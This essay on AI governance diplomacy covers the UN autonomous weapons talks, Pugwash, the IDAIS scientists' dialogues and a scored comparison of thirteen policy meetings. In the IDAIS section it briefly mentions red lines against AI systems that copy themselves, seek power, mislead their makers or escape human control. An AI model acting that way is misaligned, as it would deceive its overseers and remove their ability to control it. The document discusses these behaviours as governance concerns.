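The group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's review conference that November had to decide what came next. In October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons on 29 October.

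Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to carry on informally to get round its veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a second article by Løvold, who favours a treaty, follows the text through the last two nights and gives these versions.

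| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

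Russia's delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing them to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. They also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins with almost the same words. The members reached agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group now has until 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds them.

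JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. The Red Cross has the better argument. The members had asked for elements of an instrument in 2023, and after three years of drafting they asked for an instrument, but they still put off deciding what kind it would be.

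Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is mostly right, but the United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and it accepted two years with a binding protocol still possible.

### What a veto costs and what it buys

A rule that lets any one of 128 parties block a text will stop many texts. If each state independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, a text would pass only about 28 percent of the time. In practice the same few states object repeatedly, and the deadline also helps them. If the conference had ended without a decision, the expert group would have lapsed, which would have suited Russia but not the states that wanted rules. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico, in an account relayed by Stanciuc, that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving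 with nothing.

When one state uses its veto, other states that oppose a proposal can avoid using theirs. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, but could let Russia do most of the objecting. This makes it hard to tell how much support a treaty has. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98, though JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

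No major military is known to have given up a weapon because of the Geneva talks, and armies kept adopting autonomous weapons in the meantime. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone that could attack without a link to an operator, though it is unclear whether the drone ever did so there. Ukraine and Russia have both used drones that can follow a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal. In 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. In October 2026 it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is expected to be operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo.

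The argument for requiring consensus is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations. This worked in 1995, when CCW members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had come to rely on them. Most generals had little to lose, much as biologists in 1974 could postpone two kinds of experiment and continue with others. Armies would have more to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons, because autonomous drones are already useful in Ukraine.

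States that want a treaty could negotiate one in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for the landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions ban of 2008. They would probably get stronger rules that way, but without the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined either ban. Members can also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia.

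Abolishing the veto would not by itself bring in the great powers. No country could block the declaration at a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that 35 of the 85 countries there signed it, but the United States and China did not. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The procedure was the same both times, but the American government had changed.

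### Pugwash and the test ban

The usual precedent for informal talks is the Pugwash conferences, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The conferences and their long-serving organiser, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers credit the conferences with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

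The scientists' ideas reached governments because some of the scientists worked for them. Soviet participants needed official permission to travel and reported back afterward. Two Americans, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, attended the Moscow conference of late 1960 shortly before joining Kennedy's White House. Wiesner, who had backed McCarthy and Minsky's AI laboratory at MIT, became the president's science adviser.

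By 1962, American and Soviet talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic recorders, soon known as "black boxes", that could operate on Soviet soil without foreign staff. Soviet diplomats took up the idea within months. On 19 December, Nikita Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

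This is better evidence than exists for most meetings, because the idea was unusual and the interval was short. But the idea did not produce the treaty. The Americans would not accept fewer than seven inspections, and the talks stalled. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. In 1959 Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed another in 1961.

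Informal talks also did some harm. Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept three or four inspections, partly because of a conversation between Wiesner and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov. The Americans denied making such an offer, and Khrushchev felt cheated. Informal remarks can be mistaken for official positions, especially when the speaker advises the president.

Historians still disagree about how much credit Pugwash deserves for the 1963 treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between scientists influenced Soviet policy on testing. Other accounts give more weight to public fear of fallout, the Cuban missile crisis, and the two leaders' wish for an agreement. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet bombs and was not part of Pugwash, recalled urging his minister in 1962 to revive the idea of a partial ban. Pugwash probably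 helped each side understand what the other could detect and made the subject easier to discuss, but more likely than not the treaty would have come without it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Pugwash's era in mind. In their second statement, they recalled that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. They met first at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, have taken part: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

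At Ditchley Park the scientists asked governments to register the most capable models, and developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They went further in Beijing, where IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five things no AI system should do. It should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It also should not mislead its makers about whether it could cross any of these lines.

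On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), records that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this may have been politeness. But such access is rare. One participant, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, chairs a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so he had a more direct route to its officials than any Western guest.

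The Beijing statement didn't settle who would decide that a model had crossed a line. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists proposed in Venice that developers be required to show their own country's authorities that their systems wouldn't cross these lines. Because a government might be lenient with its national champions, the scientists also wanted an international body to coordinate standards, and suggested that countries close their markets to developers who ignored the standards. The Shanghai statement was mainly about AI systems that deceive people or escape human control.

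Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has made the strongest claim for the dialogues' influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he calls their statements a "critical and credible source of references" for many governments, including China's. Zhang took part in the dialogues and did not name a policy, so his claim is weak evidence. Two official texts might support him.

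The better candidate is the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. The ministers warned of models that replicate "without explicit human approval or permission", while the Beijing red line has "without explicit human approval and assistance". The shared danger and four identical words in a row suggest that somebody drafting in Seoul had read the scientists' statement. This evidence is not conclusive, because the ministers also used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which American researchers had been testing models for since early 2023. China did not sign the Seoul text, although its scientists had done half the work in Beijing.

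The other candidate is an AI safety framework that a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024. It warned of systems copying themselves, seeking external power and trying to seize control from people. Two of those fears are on the Beijing list, but they were common in writing about AI safety long before that, and the framework warns of them without prohibiting anything.

In September 2025 a much larger group issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on red lines and ways to enforce them by the end of 2026. The call shows that the phrase had caught on, but it is not independent support, because many of its signatories had already signed the earlier statement (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement.

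Such an agreement would be harder to check than a nuclear test ban. American aircraft could detect a Soviet atmospheric test by sampling the air far from the site, but nobody can tell from another country whether a model has learned to copy itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Jeffrey Ding looks at American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and finds that complex safety measures required close technical cooperation, during which each side risked giving away secrets. Testing a rival's best model would involve the same risk, and IDAIS can't remove it by getting eminent people to sign a statement.

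### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on any limit to military AI, and people who run track-two dialogues have good reason to want some of the credit.

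American and Chinese experts had been discussing the subject since at least October 2019, when the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua began a dialogue on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, were its leading figures. The participants discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and worked on a shared glossary, since the two sides often meant different things by the same term. Henry Kissinger met Xi in July 2023. That October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an article urging the two presidents to discuss limits on AI.

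The order of events means the expert meetings could have had some influence, but the wording suggests that the statement came from governments. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar promise. That month American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva. The United States had therefore been pressing for such a statement through official channels, in nearly the same language, and would have done so without the expert meetings.

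China's agreement needs explaining because Chinese officials often suspect that American proposals to reduce risk are meant to hold China back. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a declaration from a military AI summit in Seoul that contained the three Western powers' formula. Two months later Xi accepted a narrower version that covered only the decision. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been meeting for five years and could have told each government which words the other would accept. This is the dialogue's most plausible contribution, but the evidence for it comes mainly from participants and their institutions. Neither government has published an account of how it settled on the sentence.

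A simpler explanation is that China gave up nothing by making the promise. It had shown no sign of planning to let a machine launch its missiles, and Biden had two months left in office and wanted something to show for the meeting. On the public evidence, the official campaign is enough to explain the statement, and the expert dialogues probably made it a little easier to agree on.

The narrowing also made the sentence less useful. A president who decides to launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles still controls the decision. The three Western powers' formula covers that danger because it includes the actions that inform a decision, but the Lima sentence does not. The Lima sentence also has no means of verification. The 2026 Asilomar principles ask for audits of AI used in nuclear decisions, but China has not promised any.

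The Geneva talks between the United States and China in May 2024 had no second round under Biden. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, Xi spent three days at the White House in September 2026, and the two countries began a new dialogue on AI. The scientists and former officials who have been meeting since 2019 now have an official agenda to write for, which will make it easier to see whether any of their wording appears there.

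## Which design features went with lasting change

Biologists agreed on laboratory rules at Asilomar in 1975, and scientists agreed on red lines for AI in Beijing in 2024. NIH made a version of the Asilomar rules a condition of its grants, but no funder or regulator has done the same with the red lines. This may be because NIH already had a committee to write rules, whereas no government had planned to act on the red lines. The meetings also differed in size, subject and decade, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which differences mattered.

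### Thirteen meetings on one scale

The tables below compare thirteen meetings on eight features that organisers can at least partly control. The first table gives the scoring rules. A meeting gets 0 on a feature if neither description listed for that feature fits.

| Feature | Score of 2 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Somebody with power to act was due to decide and needed a text | Such a decision was under consideration |
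| Body | People able to commit an implementing body took part, or it had commissioned the text | Its staff attended as individuals |
| Wording | An outsider could check most of what the text asks for | An outsider could check some of it |
| Money | Money to do the work was available within a month | Money was available only for drafting or further meetings |
| Owner | The next step had both a responsible body and a date | It had one of the two |
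| Scope | One kind of activity or document | One class of technology or research |
| Repeats | Later meetings returned to the same work | Later meetings took up something else |
| Checks | Outsiders checked compliance and could impose a penalty | Outsiders checked but could not impose a penalty |
| Effect | A law, rule or regular practice changed for at least two years, and good evidence links its content to the meeting | A change lasted two years but was small or largely under way already |

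Summits produce several texts with different features, so the Seoul row covers only the companies' promises and the Paris row covers only the governments' statement. The Paris and Singapore meetings took place less than two years ago, so their zeros for effect are provisional.

| Meeting | Decision | Body | Wording | Money | Owner | Scope | Repeats | Checks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
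| Lake Como, 1972 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asilomar, 1975 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asilomar, 2017 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OECD experts, 2018–19 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| European experts, 2018–19 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
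| Senate forums, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul promises, 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore, 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| UN weapons talks, 2014–26 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The laboratory heads at Asilomar in 1975 could commit themselves to following rules but could not commit NIH, so a stricter scorer would give that meeting 1 for "Body". Bletchley Park gets 1 for effect because Britain and the United States were already building testing teams. A scorer who gave more weight to the institutes that other countries then opened might give it 2.

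All three meetings that scored 2 for effect had a decision pending. The only other meeting that scored 2 for "Decision" is the UN weapons talks, where a single objection can stop a text. Attendance by people with authority was a much poorer guide to effect, although practitioners' handbooks recommend it. Such people attended nine meetings, and three of those, including the Senate forums, have had no lasting effect. Their attendance may still be close to necessary, since only one of the other four meetings, the AAAI panel, had any effect.

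Outside checking was the feature most closely associated with lasting change. All five meetings with some checking had a lasting effect, compared with two of the other eight. If checking had been assigned at random to five of the thirteen meetings, all five would have been among the seven with a lasting effect only about 1.6 percent of the time (21 of 1,287 possible arrangements). But with eight features to compare, the chance that at least one would match this well is higher. People also tend to check promises that are worth checking, so checking may partly be a result of good wording. Watchdogs could grade the companies after Seoul because the companies had promised something specific.

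Narrow scope made little difference. The OECD and European groups covered AI in general and had more effect than most. Legislators took small, precise pieces from their broad texts, such as a definition and a stop button, so a wide agenda may do little harm if some of the wording is exact enough to copy. Velasco and colleagues, however, recommend a clear scope for AI summits, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals.

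### Three pairs of meetings

Horvitz and Selman held their AAAI panel at Asilomar, where the biologists had met 34 years earlier, and hoped to write a report as crisp and digestible as theirs. Both groups consisted of leading researchers examining their own field. The setting and the participants' standing therefore can't explain why NIH turned the biologists' report into rules while no agency acted on the AI panel's. In 1975 NIH was preparing to decide the terms on which biologists could resume the experiments they had suspended, whereas the AI researchers had suspended nothing and no agency had asked for their advice.

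Urgency and authority were both present in 1975 and both absent in 2009, so comparing these two meetings can't show which mattered more. The one-day meeting at MIT in 1974 suggests that urgency can prompt an agency to act, at least when it already funds the research in question. The eight participants felt some urgency but had no power over NIH, and NIH set up its committee within six months. The biologists also had practical precautions to recommend, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, while the AI panel had no equivalent. The biologists' programme also covered the science, which gave them an ordinary professional reason to attend. Grace notes that the organisers included it partly because they expected a discussion of risks alone to bore people.

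The Future of Life Institute held both the Puerto Rico conference and the 2017 Asilomar meeting, so comparing them helps show what money contributed. The Puerto Rico conference led to research projects, some of which probably would not have happened without the grants. The institute prepared the Asilomar text more carefully, and a state legislature endorsed it, but signing its principles did not require anyone to do new work, as accepting a grant did.

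This comparison favours grants somewhat unfairly. Funders keep lists of projects and papers, but if an engineer remembered a principle and made a safer choice, there might be no record of it. The Puerto Rico conference also came first, when a public statement by well-known AI professors was more unusual. And organisers can't guarantee a donor. Musk was already worried about AI before he arrived, so another charity could have run the same programme and produced only a letter.

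The Seoul promises and the Paris statement came from the same series of summits, nine months apart. Companies in Seoul promised a specific document by a set date, and most published at least something in time. The governments that signed the Paris statement took on no comparable task. However, the signatories were also different, France wanted a different kind of summit, and the American government had changed in between.

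Comparing the companies with the ministers at the Seoul summit avoids some of these problems, because both groups made their promises at roughly the same time, with the same host and the same next summit. The ministers promised to work together to prepare proposals for Paris on the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, but they produced no agreed thresholds. Each company had promised to publish its own document, so anyone could see which ones had failed, whereas no single government was to blame for the ministers' failure. The change of government in Washington may still account for part of the difference, since it affected diplomats more directly than companies' safety teams.

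In January 2025, before the Seoul deadline had passed, Velasco and colleagues wrote that regular summits were "essential for translating initial discussions into firm commitments". Several companies then published because of the deadline, but the next summit in the series dropped the ministers' work. Regular meetings evidently help only if someone puts earlier commitments on the agenda.

### What happened when NIH advised doctors

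Medicine offers better evidence than AI does, because hospitals record what doctors do. According to Kaluzny, in *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements*, NIH began its Consensus Development Conferences in 1977, the year after it attached rules to recombinant DNA grants. The conferences advised doctors, whose pay NIH mostly did not control, and doctors followed the advice much less than biologists had followed the grant rules.

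*Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) summarises RAND's evaluation of the programme, which used records from ten hospitals in Washington State. Doctors who had heard of a conference on breast cancer followed its recommendations more closely than doctors who hadn't. But Kaluzny explains that this difference existed before the conference, because conscientious doctors both read about it and already practised in the recommended way. Similarly, some of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments already had safety frameworks, so simply comparing signatories with other companies would give the summit too much credit.

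Canadian researchers found that obstetricians overestimated how closely they followed a national statement recommending fewer caesarean births. At least 87 percent of those surveyed in Ontario knew of the statement, most agreed with it, and a third said they had changed their practice because of it. Hospital records showed only a slight change from the previous upward trend, and actual caesarean rates were 15 to 49 percent higher than the doctors reported. The doctors may have believed their own reports, since people often remember the cases in which they followed a guideline. An AI company's account of how it keeps its promises could be wrong in the same way, so it is weak evidence unless outsiders can check the company's records.

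Norway had more success with a conference on ultrasound in pregnancy, after which the average number of scans per woman fell. Kaluzny describes three national studies of actual practice, and only the Norwegian one found an effect. He suggests this may be because Norway's health directorate adopted the conference's statement as the national guideline. That fits the pattern among the AI meetings, though one procedure in one country isn't enough to establish it.

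A randomised trial provides the strongest evidence about follow-up. In 1994 an NIH conference recommended steroids for women likely to give birth early, because the drugs help the baby to mature. Leviton, Goldenberg and colleagues (1999), in *Methods to encourage the use of antenatal corticosteroid therapy for fetal maturation*, randomly assigned 27 hospitals to two kinds of publicity. Fourteen received the usual kind, which was publication and an endorsement from the main society of obstetricians. At the other thirteen, an influential doctor and a nurse also spent a year promoting the advice through chart reminders, case discussions, monitoring and feedback.

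| Hospitals | Eligible women given steroids in the year before | In the year after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual publicity | 33.0% | 57.6% | 24.6 points |
| Usual publicity plus a year of follow-up | 32.9% | 68.3% | 35.4 points |

Active follow-up therefore added about 11 percentage points. The trial can't show how much the conference itself achieved, because every hospital received the conference's recommendations, and it can't separate the effects of the local leaders, the reminders and the feedback. Still, it is good evidence for putting a named person in charge of follow-up after a meeting.

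AI companies would probably respond less well than these hospitals. The doctors had evidence that the treatment worked, and a hospital lost nothing to its competitors by using it. A company that delays a model to finish its safety tests may lose customers. Someone doing the nurse's job at an AI company could use a checklist to remind staff of a promise they had forgotten, but would have little influence on an executive who had decided to break it.

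### What meetings do for collaboration

Some meetings aim mainly to introduce people to one another, and researchers have measured this effect more precisely than any effect on policy. Campos and colleagues found that collaboration fell by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 16 percent, after Hurricane Isaac cancelled a political science conference. Partnerships between people presenting on the same theme fell by about half, but the study found no clear effect on people in the same session.

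Campos and colleagues found no detectable fall in the number of papers these people published. Some results suggest that they found co-authors elsewhere, but the estimates are imprecise. The conference seems to have affected whom people worked with more than how much they wrote. It may also have helped them get noticed. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2018), a companion study of 29,000 articles, found that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

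In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested the effect of a single conversation. Harvard was offering $800,000 for research on medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly assigned 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to one another beside posters. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find one another.

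Of the 6,702 pairs of people who shared a room, 19 applied for a grant together, as did 33 of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms. Sharing a room thus raised the chance of a joint application by 75 percent, from 0.16 to 0.28 percent. That amounts to only about eight extra pairs, and in the simplest analysis the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. Eleven of the 19 pairs who had shared a room worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 other pairs, so sharing a room seems to have helped most when people already had something in common.

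These results give some support to the unstructured time in Puerto Rico and to small dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. They also suggest that organisers should have something ready for new partners to work on. Everyone in the Harvard experiment had about a month to apply for a grant, so it can't show what would have happened without one, but it does show that people with the same incentive still benefited from meeting.

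The comparison fails when participants aren't free to choose their partners. Two Harvard doctors can apply for a grant together if they like each other's ideas. Researchers at rival AI companies need permission from their employers, and those in China and the United States may also face export controls and security rules. A joint grant application is also very different from a government decision, and neither study shows that ministers act differently when experts know each other better.

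### Do governments keep summit promises?

Researchers linked to the University of Toronto score how well members of the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, keep the promises they make at summits. A member gets 1 for complying with a promise, 0 for work in progress and −1 for not complying. The researchers convert the average to a percentage, so 0 becomes 50 percent. If half the members comply with a promise and the other half have work in progress, the score is 75 percent.

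By this measure, governments do rather well. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit at Évian, gives the G7 an average score of 78 percent overall and 74 percent on 22 promises about digital technology and AI. But the researchers score only the promises they consider most important. The G7 Research Group's *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit* covers 20 of the 148 made there. The scores also come too early to show lasting change. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers actions up to 1 June 2026, less than a year after the leaders met. Anthropic's public pledge to pause lasted more than two years before the company dropped it, so a check after one year would have missed the change.

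*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* analyses 5,407 scores for 277 promises made between 2008 and 2018 to look for features that go with compliance. Rapson and Kirton (2024) judge that two features have the most plausible causal link with compliance: a meeting of ministers on the same subject in the year of the summit, and more binding language in the promise. They think the ministers' meetings may help governments exchange information and coordinate policy. This supports the Oxford proposal for technical meetings between AI summits. But governments are more likely to send ministers to discuss a subject they already care about, so that interest may explain both the meetings and the compliance.

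The evidence on wording is weaker. Kulik, in *G7 France*, finds that compliance with promises on gender equality averaged 76 percent when the text included details such as how to carry them out, and 73 percent when it didn't. That difference is too small to guide the design of a summit. Research cited by the Global Solutions Initiative finds that timetables of several years strongly reduce compliance with G20 promises, but this may be an artefact of the method. If researchers score every promise before the next summit, a government that is on schedule to finish in year three will still be scored as work in progress.

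Specific promises can also score worse because they require more. In 2015 the Global Governance Program reported average compliance of 73.5 percent for the G7's general promises on climate change and 56 percent for its promises on climate finance. Governments find it easier to act on climate change in some way than to pay a stated sum. An organiser could therefore get a high score by writing promises that require almost nothing. Nearly every signatory of the New Delhi declaration, for example, could probably show that it had done something to spread the benefits of AI. For AI summits, 60 percent compliance with a demanding promise might represent more progress than 95 percent compliance with an easy one.

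### How far to trust the comparison

There are only thirteen meetings, while eight features with three possible scores each can combine in 6,561 ways. The features also tend to occur together, and statistical methods can't separate the effects of features that rarely vary separately. All six meetings with a 2 for "Owner" also have a 2 for "Body" and at least some money, because an organisation that can commit itself to act usually has staff, a budget and a calendar. The OECD and European groups have the same scores on seven of the eight features, so they are almost one case counted twice.

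The features also clearly leave out something important. The 1972 Lake Como meeting, the AAAI panel and the 2017 Asilomar meeting scored the same on all eight, but only the AAAI panel led to a lasting institution. It did so because Horvitz kept thinking about the subject for five years and could afford to endow a study. Michie was at least as persistent after 1972, but he needed other people's money. Organisers can look for participants who are likely to persist, but they can't easily tell in advance who will also have the money.

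Hindsight makes the pattern look neater than it was. Anyone who knows that European legislators copied the phrase "stop button" will notice how specific it was, and may overlook an equally specific phrase in a report that nobody used. Two people scoring the same meeting without knowing its results would probably disagree on several features. Scoring meetings in advance would be a fairer test. Governments with authority are due to attend the Geneva summit in June 2027, but the published plans so far include no pending decision, specific text or person responsible for the next step. If the Swiss keep to those plans and the summit still changes a law or a regular practice, the comparison will be less trustworthy.

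Political conditions may also matter more than any of these design features. Deaths from escaped smallpox had made British officials nervous about laboratories before Asilomar, and ChatGPT had made ministers interested in AI before Bletchley Park. Organisers can take advantage of such conditions but can't create them, and the French hosts of the Paris summit couldn't have changed the result of the American election three months earlier.

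### Were the decisions coming anyway?

Even if all the scores are right, the effective meetings may merely have recorded decisions that were already coming. That would explain why a pending decision is the feature most closely tied to a 2 for effect. The meetings mostly did not determine whether anyone acted at all. NIH would very probably have written rules without the 1975 conference, the EU would have regulated AI without its expert group, and Britain had a testing team before Bletchley Park.

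The sceptic's argument is much weaker at explaining what those decisions contained. The 10-litre limit, the stop button and the OECD definition of AI all came from expert meetings. The definition is the hardest for the sceptic to explain, because the US Congress had not asked for it. Such details can matter for years, since a definition determines which companies a law covers.

The UN weapons talks are evidence against the sceptic's view, which implies that a pending decision should also be enough on its own. Members had to decide on their next step in 2021 and again in 2026, but the texts they agreed on fell well short of what most of them wanted. The sceptic might reply that no decision to regulate was really coming, but the theory can't be tested if only success can show that one was. Evidence of a coming decision has to predate the meeting, in the form of a committee appointed, a budget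 approved or a bill introduced. The AAAI panel had none of these behind it, but it still led to the Stanford study.

The steroid trial avoids this problem when measuring the effect of follow-up, but not the effect of meetings themselves. Steroid use was rising quickly even at hospitals that got only the usual publicity, so much of the change might have happened anyway. But the trial randomly chose which hospitals got an extra year of attention, and those hospitals improved by about 11 points more than the others. Nobody has tried this with promises by AI companies. A government that had collected promises from twenty companies could randomly choose ten for regular visits and compare the results after a year, although with so few companies only a large difference would be detectable.
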